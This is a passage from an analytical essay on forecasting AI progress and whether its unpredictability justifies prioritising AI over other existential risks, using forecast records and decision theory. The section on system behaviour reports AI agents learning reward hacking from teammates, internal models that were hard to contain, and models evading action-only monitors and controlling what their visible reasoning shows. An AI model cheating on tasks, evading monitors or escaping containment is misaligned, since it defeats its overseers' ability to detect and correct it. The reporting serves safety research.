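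Forecasts without the two-year rule were also late. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median date for when anyone would next solve a Millennium problem had been July 2030. A separate Metaculus question, *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024), required AI to work alone and the solution to be published in a journal. Its median was December 2035, though only 17 people had answered it.

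The last few months before the Riemann proof are better evidence of unpredictability, because by then everyone knew that AI was advancing quickly in mathematics. In August, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) described an attempt on the hypothesis that failed but unexpectedly produced progress on a related problem. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* judged that the hypothesis itself was no closer to being solved. In October, OpenAI announced a proof of a weaker version, which the Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating had never expected to see in his lifetime. The full proof came six weeks later. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* adds that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently guessed 2050 for an AI-assisted proof, and that superforecasters had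 put the chance of another Millennium problem being solved by the end of the year at 10%.

At the beginning of 2025, however, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that his company might be a year and a half from solving a Millennium problem. Mayland gave this remark more weight than anything else and forecast a 40% chance for 2030, twice the panel's median. The first solution came about twenty months after the remark, from a rival company. One good prediction is not much of a track record, given how many bold claims chief executives make, but it does show that the event could be roughly foreseen.

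AI improved just as fast on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard math problems with answers that a computer can check. The median LEAP expert expected AI to score 75% on the benchmark's three easier tiers by 2030, and fewer than a quarter of the experts expected 90% or more. On the hardest tier, Tier 4, the best score was about 5% when Epoch AI launched it in July 2025. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version, and Epoch AI had declared the tier saturated, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

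Forecasts of task length became outdated even more quickly. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, times skilled people on software tasks and then finds how long a task a model can complete at a given success rate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a LEAP survey from April and May 2026, when the longest task at 80% success was about an hour and a half. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours for the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a measurement of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

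*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November the best models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of such tasks was doubling every 3.6 months. Faisal does not give the success rate, which makes a large difference. For GPT-5, METR found a task length of 2 hours and 17 minutes at 50% success but only 25 minutes at 80%, as *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) noted. If the November figure is for 50% success and the same ratio holds, a 40-hour week corresponds to about seven hours at 80%. That is only a rough conversion between different sets of tasks, but it is twice what the experts and superforecasters expected, and close to the eight hours that the median expert did not expect until 2030.

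### Forecasts that ran too high

People have sometimes overestimated AI as well as underestimated it. In 1958 two of the field's founders, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. The world chess champion did not lose to a computer until 1997. In *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965), Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

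Geoffrey Hinton's mistake in 2016 was more instructive, because he made a reasonable forecast about what AI could do but drew the wrong conclusion about a profession. He said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better than they did within five years, or perhaps ten. Software did become very good at reading many kinds of scan, but hospitals went on hiring radiologists, who also talk to other doctors, decide which scans to take and answer for the result.

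Self-driving cars followed a similar course. In 2019 Elon Musk predicted more than a million robotaxis on the road within about a year. In the last quarter of 2024, unsupervised self-driving cars provided an estimated 0.27% of American ride-hailing trips. The median LEAP expert expected 7.3% in 2027. Mayland expected 2.2%, mainly because companies have to expand city by city and deal with one set of regulations after another. He thinks AI in general gains capabilities quickly but is put to use slowly.

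*AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a couple of years, has had a more confusing history. In August 2025, people replying to tdo pointed out that GPT-5's 25 minutes fell far short of the roughly four hours that the scenario's steepest curve implied for the end of the year. Scores on a coding benchmark were also behind, and the group later revised its dates. Yet by May 2026 the best measured model had passed three hours, so the curve had been too steep, but only by several months.

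By autumn 2026, people were calling the scenario both too slow and wildly too fast. METR studied Anthropic's internal records and estimated that capabilities there were advancing roughly twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi puts this several months ahead of the scenario and notes that METR's staff had not expected it.

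Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reaches the opposite conclusion from data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. Models succeeded 80% of the time only on tasks that took about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after Naam's own adjustment, and nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on benchmarks were 33 and 41 times longer, and the original *AI 2027* curve was more than 100 times too high.

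Part of that gap arises because METR times generally skilled programmers, whereas a specialist who knows the code might finish in a tenth of the time. Even a tenfold correction would leave the benchmark estimates three or four times too high, though, and Naam finds that the gap is widening. Both verdicts could be right if AI speeds up research a good deal but still fails at many of the ordinary jobs people give it. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whom Naam cites, find that higher spending explains much of the acceleration, which would make it weaker evidence that AI is improving itself.

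### Is this unpredictability or just a bias?

If forecasters always guessed too low by about the same amount, they could correct for it by raising their guesses, and AI would be fairly predictable. Unpredictability in the stronger sense is the error that would remain after that correction. Little such error seems to remain in forecasts of benchmark scores a year ahead. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examines the predictions that 421 people made around the start of 2025.

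| Benchmark | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 is a human expert's score) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer-security contests) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |

These forecasters were unusually bullish about AI, and half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. They did much better than the participants in the XPT. Their shorter horizon and the several years of steep progress they could extrapolate from probably helped more than their bullishness. Those who expected such machines later did slightly better than the rest, though the difference is small enough to be chance.

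Forecasters have also begun to adjust. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, LEAP participants raised their estimates of AI's impact by 2040, and superforecasters raised theirs about twice as much as experts did. On a scale where electricity scores 8 and agriculture 9, the average superforecaster moved from 7.50 to 7.89. But the adjustment has been uneven, as the panel's median forecasts were low again, this time for a hard programming benchmark. The Forecasting Research Institute noted that it had found underestimates before.

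So a good part of the XPT's error was a bias that people could have reduced, but the rest of the record is harder to explain that way. The same group was 20 points too low on computer security and 7 points too high on fixing software, so no single correction would have helped with both. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of AI's biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear dangers from medium to high that year, and the company did. Many had argued that a model was unlikely to invent a truly new kind of threat, but they overlooked that a model could also meet OpenAI's standard by giving meaningful help to someone with only basic training. This error matters more for existential risk than an error about any test score, and it came from misjudging what the scores would mean in practice.

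The timing of landmarks is hard to predict for a different reason. A benchmark averages over many problems, so lucky and unlucky results tend to cancel out and the score rises fairly smoothly. A landmark such as proving the Riemann hypothesis depends on a single problem, which a system either solves or does not. AI can improve steadily for years without being able to solve such a problem, then become able to within a few months. Many of the events that worry people about AI may be similarly hard to time, because they depend on when some system first becomes able to do a particular dangerous thing.

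AI progress is also getting harder to measure. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete 12-hour tasks, but the plausible range ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set. Lee (2026) concludes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration was real. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that by November METR's own staff were also finding measurement more difficult.

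High benchmark scores also don't guarantee good work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that when Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own research, none met the standard it expects of employees. The six included the two models that top Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores, so someone could forecast the index perfectly and still be surprised by what the models can and can't do.

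### How a given system will behave

Developers can know what an AI system is capable of without knowing how it will behave. They train it on examples and rewards instead of writing out its behaviour line by line, so they must discover much of that behaviour by testing. Suppose a model misbehaves once in every 10,000 tasks. A test of 1,000 tasks would miss the problem about nine times out of ten. If the model then handled a million tasks a day, it would misbehave about a hundred times a day, and the developer might not have foreseen the early incidents.

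AI systems can also behave differently in groups than alone. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Sumer Vaid, 2026) describes experiments with about 20,000 AI agents built on six leading models. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after they saw a teammate's cheat accepted. Rejecting the teammate's cheat did little to prevent this, and the cheating carried over to new tasks. A company that had tested these agents only one at a time would have had good evidence that they were honest, but would have failed to predict their cheating in teams.

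AI developers may also have been surprised by their own strongest models. Axios reported in November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI both had internal models that proved hard to contain or control in tests (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*). The details are not public, so outsiders cannot judge how serious the failures were or whether anyone at the companies had expected them.

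For several years, developers have had an unusually good source of warning because many models write out their reasoning before they act. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that this source is getting less reliable. Models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and they can better control what their reasoning shows when asked to. When researchers told models to escape from weak simulated enclosures, recent models also more often evaded a monitor that saw only their actions. Because the models were following instructions, the tests measure what they can hide, not how often they would choose to. The institute also found that no other method can yet fully replace visible reasoning, so developers have less reliable warning as the systems become more capable.

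This behaviour was predictable in general but not in detail. Researchers had warned for years that systems trained to get high scores would learn to cheat for them, but could not predict which model would cheat, on which task, or how readily cheating would spread from one agent to another. The general warning may be enough to justify building safeguards, but a company deciding whether to release a particular model needs the details. Almost nobody had published numerical forecasts of such behaviour, so there is no equivalent of the XPT results to show how far off expectations were.

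### What society does with it

The best-documented surprise about AI's effects on society is the revenue of AI companies. The forecasters who predicted the 2025 benchmarks so well gave a median forecast of $16 billion for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of that year. The actual figure was $30.4 billion.

The forecasts were too low partly because the survey supplied a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which relied on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch AI puts the true figure for the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion. Many respondents assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, but even tripling the better figure gives $19.2 billion, which is still far too low because revenue grew almost fivefold. Even people who expected AI to transform the world within a few years underestimated how much customers would soon pay for it.

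Society's uptake of AI does not always lag behind its capabilities. It has lagged in radiology and self-driving cars, but revenue grew faster than forecasters expected, perhaps because a company can buy access to a model in an afternoon, without a licence or a new building. The same forecasters expected about 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, and the figure was around 0.6%. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* likewise summarises the forecasts in that year's survey as about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue and too high on public attention.

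Epoch AI suggests that forecasts of real-world effects were worse partly because forecasters had less good data to extrapolate from, and it recommends collecting more. More data would help with forecasting revenue, which companies have to count anyway. It is much harder to know what to measure for the effects most directly relevant to existential risk, such as how much authority people hand over to AI systems and whether they could take it back.

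## Does unpredictability strengthen the case for priority or weaken it?

In the simplest calculation, uncertainty about a risk's probability doesn't change how much the risk matters. Yet advocates of giving AI priority, including Price, often treat its unpredictability as a further reason to worry about it.

Suppose researchers know that one threat has a 2% chance of ending in catastrophe. They understand a second threat much less well, and think its chance is equally likely to be 0.1% or 3.9%. If a catastrophe means a loss of 100 units, the first threat has an expected loss of 2. The second has an expected loss of either 0.1 or 3.9, which averages to 2. Someone who ranks threats by expected value should therefore rank them equally.

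Many people find this hard to accept because they dislike unknown odds. If drawing a red ball wins a prize, most people would rather draw from an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than from one with an unknown mixture. Some decision theorists think this dislike is reasonable and build it into their decision rules. Such a rule would give the uncertain threat extra weight, but it would also count against any remedy with uncertain effects.

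Over a long period, uncertainty can make a threat look less serious. If humanity faced a known 2% risk every century, it would have a 36% chance of surviving for fifty centuries. If the risk per century were equally likely to be 0.1% or 3.9%, the chance of survival would be 54%, because in half the cases the world would be almost safe.

Unpredictability strengthens the case for priority only under further conditions, for example if larger disasters do disproportionate harm or if people can learn more before they have to decide.

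### Harm that grows faster than severity

Uncertainty about how bad a disaster would be can raise its expected harm, unlike uncertainty about whether it will happen. Suppose harm equals severity squared. A disaster known to have a severity of 5 does 25 units of harm. If the severity is equally likely to be 0 or 10, it still averages 5, but the expected harm is half of 100, or 50. Expected harm rises because a severity of 10 does 75 more units of harm than a severity of 5, while a severity of 0 does only 25 fewer.

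Climate economists have long used curves of this kind. In the standard models, damage rises with the square of temperature, and greater wealth can make up for it. Martin Weitzman (2011) explains in *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* that this is reasonable if warming mainly raises food prices and the demand for air conditioning. If warming mainly destroys things that money cannot replace, such as species or health, a different formula fits better, and it implies much deeper cuts in emissions even when the temperature is known.

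AI could do both kinds of damage. A government can partly compensate people who lose their jobs, but nobody could compensate humanity for losing control of its future. Parfit's comparison of the two nuclear wars also implies that harm rises steeply at the point where recovery becomes impossible. So uncertainty about whether an AI disaster would be moderate or irreversible adds to the expected harm. This argument does not help with extinction alone, because extinction either happens or it doesn't. Only its probability is uncertain, so the 2% example applies again.

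In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) developed a more radical version of the argument, based on heavy (or fat) tails. A distribution has a heavy tail if outcomes become rarer only slowly as they become more extreme. If disasters ten times as severe are a hundred times as rare, each tenfold step up in severity adds only a tenth as much to the expected loss as the step before. But if they are only five times as rare, each step adds twice as much, and the total grows without limit unless something caps the damage.

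Weitzman argued that ignorance about a distribution makes its tails heavier. People have to estimate the distribution from past events, few of which are extreme. Suppose a quantity follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5. The chance that it exceeds its average by 6 or more is about 1 in 32,000. If we don't know the standard deviation and think it is equally likely to be 1 or 2, the chance is about 1 in 1,500, roughly twenty times as high, even though the average of the two is still 1.5.

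For climate change, Weitzman combined 22 published studies and estimated about a 5% chance that a doubling of carbon dioxide would eventually warm the planet by more than 7°C. He then allowed for gases escaping from thawing soils and assumed a 5% chance of more than 10°C and a 1% chance of more than 20°C. He called these "unbelievably crude ballpark estimates". Research has since lowered the estimated chance of extreme warming. In 2021 the UN's climate panel judged that a doubling would very likely bring between 2°C and 5°C of warming.

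Weitzman used this reasoning to derive what he called the dismal theorem. Under its assumptions, the expected loss is limited only by how bad people decide the worst case could be, and no amount of past data can settle that. His fellow economist William Nordhaus (2010) replied that the theorem holds only under limited conditions on both the structure of the uncertainty and people's aversion to risk. Weitzman objected to the common shortcut of treating small, imprecise probabilities as exactly zero, but he did not want anyone to abandon cost-benefit analysis.

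He also listed other possible disasters on a comparable scale, including pandemics, asteroids, nuclear proliferation and "runaway computer systems". He thought climate change was more critical than any of these, though he admitted that this might be "little more than raw intuition". He reasoned that astronomers know enough about asteroid orbits and past collisions to say with some confidence that the risk is very low. Genetically modified crops worried him less than climate change because evolution has already tried countless combinations of genes, whereas nobody had ever injected so much greenhouse gas into the atmosphere so quickly. Advanced AI has no precedent either, so by this standard it is more like climate change than asteroids. That strengthens the case for giving AI priority over well-understood threats, but not over other new technologies such as synthetic biology.

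### What it is worth to find out

The value of information is how much better people can expect a decision to turn out if they learn something before making it. This favours uncertain threats. Suppose that removing either of the original risks costs 1 unit. The 2% risk has an expected loss of 2 units, so removing it is worthwhile. The uncertain risk has the same expected loss, so people who can learn nothing more should remove it too.

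Now suppose a study could reveal which case holds. If the chance of catastrophe is 3.9%, people pay 1 to remove the risk. If the chance is 0.1%, they keep their money and accept an expected loss of 0.1. The two results are equally likely, so the study lowers the expected cost from 1 to 0.55 and is worth up to 0.45. A study of the known 2% risk would be worthless because it could not change what anyone did.

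Unpredictability is a reason to pay more attention to a poorly understood threat, but it favours research before direct spending. A funder might therefore give AI priority in its budget for testing, measurement and forecasting, while spending most of its money for protective action on threats with known remedies. AI's unpredictability does not justify spending heavily on one favoured solution.

Information is also valuable only if it could change the decision. If removing the risk took 5 units, removing it wouldn't be worthwhile even in the 3.9% case, and the study would again be worthless. The study's value also falls quickly as it becomes less reliable. It would be worth only 0.07 units if it were right 80% of the time, and nothing at 75%, because even after a reassuring result the expected loss would be 1.05 units and removing the risk for 1 unit would still be worthwhile. This is a problem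 for studies of AI, whose abilities and behaviour are getting harder to measure.

A ten-year research programme also has little value if the danger arrives in five years. Anyone who shares Christiano's fear of an AI takeover within three years has good reason to fund protection now, alongside the research.

### Keeping the choice open

Learning is most valuable before an irreversible step. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that uncertainty about an activity's environmental costs can reduce its net benefit, and that an efficient policy will then usually restrict the activity to some extent.

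Suppose a government could build a dam that would bring benefits of 10 but flood a valley. The valley is worth either nothing or 18, with equal probability, so building now has an expected gain of 1. If biologists will soon know what the valley is worth, the government can wait and build only if it is worth nothing. Waiting gives it an even chance of gaining 10, for an expected gain of 5, minus any loss from the delay. The difference of 4, before subtracting that loss, is the quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

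In AI, the equivalent of flooding the valley might be releasing a model whose files anyone can copy, or giving AI systems authority that people could not take back. If the effects of such a step are hard to predict and people are likely to learn more about them soon, there is a good case for waiting. That is true even if the step has a positive expected value, as it was for the dam.

But the example assumes that the biologists will learn about the valley whether or not anyone builds there. Arrow and Fisher made the same assumption, as the economist Michael Hanemann (1985) pointed out in *Quasi-Option Value*. The assumption holds only partly for AI. Researchers could not have discovered that AI agents learn to cheat from one another until there were capable agents to test, and a complete halt would stop some of the learning that was the reason for halting. Slower development or release in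 stages might preserve more of the option value. Hanemann (1989) also found, in *Information and the concept of option value*, that some standard conclusions need changing when people can choose among many levels of development instead of all or nothing.

Waiting can cause irreversible losses. Weitzman noted that greenhouse gases accumulate more or less permanently, but that nobody can recover money spent on clean technology that turns out to be unnecessary. With AI, the main loss from waiting is the technology's benefits, which are as unpredictable as its harms. If AI might cause disasters nobody has thought of, it might also prevent some, or cure diseases that researchers now consider hopeless.

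McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, tried to quantify this trade-off. The risk from creating a superintelligence comes mostly at one moment, so extra years of preparation can reduce it. Other risks, such as asteroid strikes, accumulate as long as humanity lacks the means to prevent them. McAleese estimated that each extra year of safety research would lower the AI risk by about one percentage point, while a year's delay would add only about 0.0001 points of natural risk. On those figures, delay is clearly worthwhile unless human-made dangers such as engineered pathogens add more than about a point a year. The one-point figure is little more than a guess, because it assumes that the risk starts at 50% and that researchers need about fifty years to solve the problem.

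Unforeseen benefits and unforeseen harms count equally in expected value, but humanity can usually still obtain a delayed benefit, whereas it cannot recover from extinction. The delay is still a serious loss to anyone who dies waiting for a cure.

Waiting to build a technology is also different from waiting to regulate it. In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, described a problem now called the Collingridge dilemma. When a technology is new, people can still control it easily but do not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are obvious, control has become "costly and slow", because industries and habits have grown up around the technology. The value of information is a reason to delay an irreversible technology, but a government that delays its own preparations may lose the chance to act on what it learns.

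The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a similar "evidence dilemma". Governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may expose society to serious harm. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) applies Collingridge's dilemma to generative AI, many of whose risks became apparent only after companies had released it widely. Better knowledge alone would not solve the problem. *Social Control of Technological Risks* points out that control also takes technical skill, administrative capacity, legal authority and political support, which governments can't create quickly.

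Collingridge still thought control was possible. The innovation scholars Audley Genus and Andy Stirling write in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that he recommended keeping several technical options open, choosing technologies whose errors people can correct, and preventing any one system from becoming too entrenched. He also thought that many small units made it easier to change course than a few very large ones with specialised, expensive infrastructure. The most capable AI comes from a handful of companies with enormous data centres, which looks a lot like the arrangement he warned against. But inspectors would find a few large sites easier to watch than thousands of small ones.

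His advice suits an unpredictable technology because it doesn't require anyone to know which disaster is coming. A government can require developers to report incidents, or make sure hospitals could keep running if they had to withdraw an AI system. Such measures help against many failures and are fairly easy to reverse if they prove unnecessary.

### Efforts to steer AI can backfire

If AI's effects are unpredictable, so are the effects of trying to change them. Suppose a project has a 55% chance of cutting existential risk by one percentage point and a 45% chance of raising it by one point. The expected reduction is 0.55 minus 0.45, or 0.1 points. A project that was certain to cut existential risk from another source by 0.2 points would be twice as good, even though its largest possible effect is smaller.

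The gain also depends heavily on the 55%. If the true figure were 50%, the project would achieve nothing on average, and below that it would do harm. Few people could know to within five points how likely a research programme or a law is to help. Here too, learning first could be very valuable. Finding out in advance whether the project would help, and dropping it if not, would raise the expected gain from 0.1 points to 0.55.

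Critics of AI safety work say it has already backfired by speeding up AI development. Their main example is training AI on human ratings, a technique that Christiano and other safety researchers developed to make AI systems do what people want. It also made language models much more pleasant to use, and OpenAI used it to build ChatGPT, whose success in late 2022 drew a great deal of money and competition into the field. People worried about AI risk also helped found OpenAI and Anthropic, which are now among the companies advancing the technology fastest.

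Both facts are well established, but the resulting harm is much harder to establish. Language models were improving anyway, and another company might have released a popular chatbot within months. Christiano has defended the work partly by arguing that researchers could hardly tackle harder safety problems before putting the basic solutions into practice. Nobody can rerun the past decade without safety researchers to see who is right. But the episode does show how a project can backfire even if it achieves its goal, because a system that follows instructions better is both safer and easier to sell.

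Some kinds of work carry less of this danger. A better way to detect deception in a model, or a plan for responding to an AI-assisted cyberattack, adds less to a product's appeal than making the model more helpful does. McAleese recommends "robustly positive" actions, including research on existential risk, AI governance and AI safety. That list is too broad because it covers the work whose effects the critics dispute. Each project needs its own assessment.

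Inaction on AI also has unpredictable consequences, so the possibility that work on AI risk will backfire is a poor argument for doing nothing. It is a better argument for focusing on threats whose remedies are well understood, which challenges the case for giving AI priority. A funder might reasonably believe that AI is the larger danger and still put the next million dollars into disease surveillance, because the effects of surveillance are easier to predict.

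### Cluelessness

Some philosophers think there is a much deeper problem, cluelessness, which means being unable to say whether an act's long-run effects are good or bad on balance. In 2000 James Lenman used it as an objection to consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends on its consequences. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman*, his argument is that many acts, even apparently trivial ones, influence which people will come into existence. Those people influence others in turn, so the effects multiply indefinitely, and the consequences anyone can foresee are a tiny part of the total.

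Hilary Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), gives the example of helping an old lady across the road. Helping her delays other people by a few seconds, which affects who meets whom and which children they conceive. Everything those children do is then partly a result of the help, and will almost certainly matter more than the help itself.

Such effects do not fade with time, because the number of altered lives grows with each generation. The good and bad effects cancel out only partly. Similarly, a walker who takes 10,000 equal steps, each forwards or backwards at random, ends up on average about 80 steps from the start, and this average distance keeps growing as the walk goes on.

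Greaves answers that these effects cancel in expectation, even though they will not cancel in fact. Helping the old lady might lead to the birth of a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, but so might not helping her, and nobody has any reason to think one more likely than the other. That leaves only the foreseeable benefit to guide the choice. She calls this kind of uncertainty "simple cluelessness" and considers it harmless.

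This reasoning depends on treating possibilities as equally likely when there is no reason to favour one over another, a rule that can give contradictory answers. Someone who knows nothing about a book's colour might give "red" a probability of one half, because the book is either red or not, or a much smaller probability, because there are many colours. Greaves accepts that the rule fails in general, but thinks some restricted version must be right, since even medical statistics relies on one. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* rejects her distinction between simple and complex cases and concludes that cluelessness is a bigger problem than she believes. *Clues for Consequentialists* is more optimistic. It argues on statistical grounds that we can expect certain patterns of action to turn out better than others, even though most consequences of each act remain unknown.

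Complex cluelessness, as Greaves calls it, is more serious for work on AI. It arises when people have good reasons to think that one act's unforeseen effects will be much better than another's, good reasons to think they will be much worse, and no clear way to weigh these reasons. Her example is a charity that gives out bed nets to prevent malaria. Saving children's lives also changes the size of the population for generations, and there are serious arguments both that this is good and that it is bad. These arguments concern different subjects and rest on different evidence, so nobody can assume that they cancel out.

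AI safety work fits this description quite well. It might prevent a catastrophe, or it might make dangerous systems commercially attractive sooner and reassure people who should be worried. Greaves explores the idea that a reasonable person in that situation would hold a range of probabilities rather than a single one. If the 55% in the earlier example were replaced by a range of 45% to 65%, the project's expected effect would run from raising the risk by 0.1 points to cutting it by 0.3.

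It is not obvious what someone with such a range should do. A permissive rule allows any act unless some alternative is better at every probability in the range. It would allow both starting the project and leaving it alone, so it would permit work on AI without giving it priority. A strict rule forbids an act if an alternative is better at even one probability in the range. It would forbid both options, leaving no acceptable choice. Greaves admits that the right response may be to settle on a best guess and act on it. People could then use the ordinary calculation again, though with considerable discomfort.

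More recent work concerns outcomes that nobody has conceived of. DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, argues that people who want to benefit everyone, however distant, cannot compare strategies by expected value because they are unaware of many of the futures that matter. Greaves and the philosopher William MacAskill have compared us to medieval people trying to improve the distant future, who might have tried to spread Christianity, perhaps by force, without considering how much good science could do. Greaves and MacAskill think we can still act sensibly on what we know, as people do under ordinary uncertainty. DiGiovanni disagrees, arguing that we can average over known possibilities but have no principled way to value unknown ones.

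Critics of this argument point out that an amateur chess player can have good reasons for a move, such as protecting the king, without knowing what a grandmaster would see. The comparison helps only up to a point, because players know from millions of finished games that protecting the king is wise, while nobody has yet seen the outcome of an attempt to steer a civilisation through the arrival of advanced AI.

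A summary of the argument, also titled *Cluelessness*, restricts its conclusion to impartial altruism, so even if the argument succeeds, people's other reasons for acting are unaffected. A parent who wants her children to survive the next thirty years does not need to know how the next million years will go. She still has to judge whether a particular safety project would help within those thirty years, and that question is hard, but evidence can bear on it. Cluelessness therefore weakens the case for protecting people alive now much less than it weakens arguments like Bostrom's, in which nearly all the value comes from lives in the distant future.

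### How small a probability should count

Price made the case for precaution more fully in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) than in his article about the taxi ten years earlier. The title sums up his rule that the worse a possible disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Institutions already adjust their standards to how bad a mistake would be. Emergency departments admit many patients who turn out not to be having heart attacks, because sending home someone who is having one would be far worse. Criminal courts let some guilty people go free to avoid convicting the innocent.

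Price illustrates the danger of ignoring a warning with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986. Engineers had warned that cold weather could damage the seals in its booster rockets, and managers overruled them. NASA's managers said they aimed for a catastrophic failure rate of 1 in 100,000, while engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100 launches. For AI, Price suggests a standard at least as strict as that of commercial aviation, which has about one serious accident in 10 million flights. A 5% chance of catastrophe is 500,000 times as large as that. A single flight is an odd unit of comparison for a technology that affects everyone at once, but the gap is so wide that a better unit would hardly matter.

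Price was responding to an editorial in *Nature* that dismissed talk of existential risk from AI as "fearmongering", and his argument against outright dismissal is convincing. People who want to set the risk aside need to be extremely confident that it is negligible, and disagreement among leading researchers makes such confidence hard to justify. But a reason not to ignore a risk is far from enough to give it priority. The same standard also applies to precautions, so if an attempt to make AI safer had even a small chance of causing a catastrophe, that chance would need the same attention.

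Without a lower limit on probability, the rule can also lead to absurd results. A stranger might ask for your wallet and promise to use magic to save a trillion trillion lives. If the stakes are large enough, handing over the wallet has a huge expected value even though the promise is almost certainly false. Philosophers call it fanaticism to let tiny probabilities of vast stakes determine decisions. Bostrom's calculation of the value of future lives raises the same worry.

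The usual reply is that the risk from AI is not tiny. McAleese cites a survey of experts with a median estimate of 5% for an extremely bad outcome, and Ord's figure of 10% for this century. People buy insurance against events much less likely than 5%. At that level of risk, the argument also doesn't need astronomical numbers of future people. With about eight billion people alive today, cutting the risk of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point would save eight million lives in expectation.

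A critic can answer that what matters is the chance that one person's work makes the difference. That chance is tiny. If 10,000 people together cut the risk by a tenth of a percentage point, each of them cuts it by an average of one in 10 million. But an engineer checking one aircraft part or a citizen casting one vote also has a tiny chance of making the difference, and few people think it fanatical to do either. In this example, each person's share still comes to 800 lives saved in expectation, all of them among people living now.

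The reply works only for people who believe the risk is around several per cent. Someone who puts it at one in a billion, and worries only because the future could be vast, can still be accused of fanaticism. Several per cent is also far more than Price's rule requires, so nuclear war and engineered pandemics could be much less likely than that and still deserve serious attention. Choosing among these risks requires estimates of how likely each one is to end in extinction or permanent ruin, which the rule doesn't provide.

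## How does the risk from AI compare with nuclear war, pandemics and climate change?

The best-known ranking of these threats comes from Ord's *The Precipice*. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a hundred years at 1 in 10 from AI, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, and about 1 in 1,000 each from nuclear war and climate change. But these figures are one philosopher's judgements and were not calculated from a model, so they give little support for putting AI first.

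A better test uses estimates from people who assessed several risks under the same definitions. Even these estimates can also reflect a person's general pessimism. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* notes that XPT participants who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher ones for biological and nuclear risk. How someone ranks the threats may therefore be more informative than the size of their estimates.

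### How the same forecasters rate different threats

Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the tournament's AI results with the Forecasting Research Institute, compared the superforecasters' median estimates with Ord's. In the tournament, a catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people were left. The table adds Ord's figure for climate change, which has no counterpart in the superforecasters' estimates.

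| Cause | Ord: existential catastrophe by 2120 | Superforecasters: catastrophe by 2100 | Superforecasters: extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 4% | 0.074% |
| Engineered pathogens | 3.3% | 0.8% | 0.01% |
| Natural pathogens | 0.01% | 1% | 0.0018% |
| Climate change | 0.1% | – | – |
| Asteroids and other natural disasters | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.0043% |
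| Any cause | 16.7% | 9.05% | 1% |

The superforecasters thought nuclear war was about twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity. But they thought AI was five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction, and more than thirty times as likely as all pathogens together. So people who consider the AI risk small may still rank it first, but only as a cause of extinction.

The order reverses because the superforecasters expected most nuclear wars and pandemics to leave survivors. Dividing their extinction figures by their catastrophe figures suggests that about one AI catastrophe in 6 would end in extinction, compared with one nuclear catastrophe in 54 and one pandemic in about 150. These ratios are rough because they compare medians from separate questions, but the pattern is plausible. Survivors can rebuild after a war or a pandemic ends, whereas AI systems that had taken control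 might keep it. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* cites Metaculus forecasts in which AI accounts for nearly half the probability of a global catastrophe, and also treats AI catastrophes as far harder to recover from than the others.

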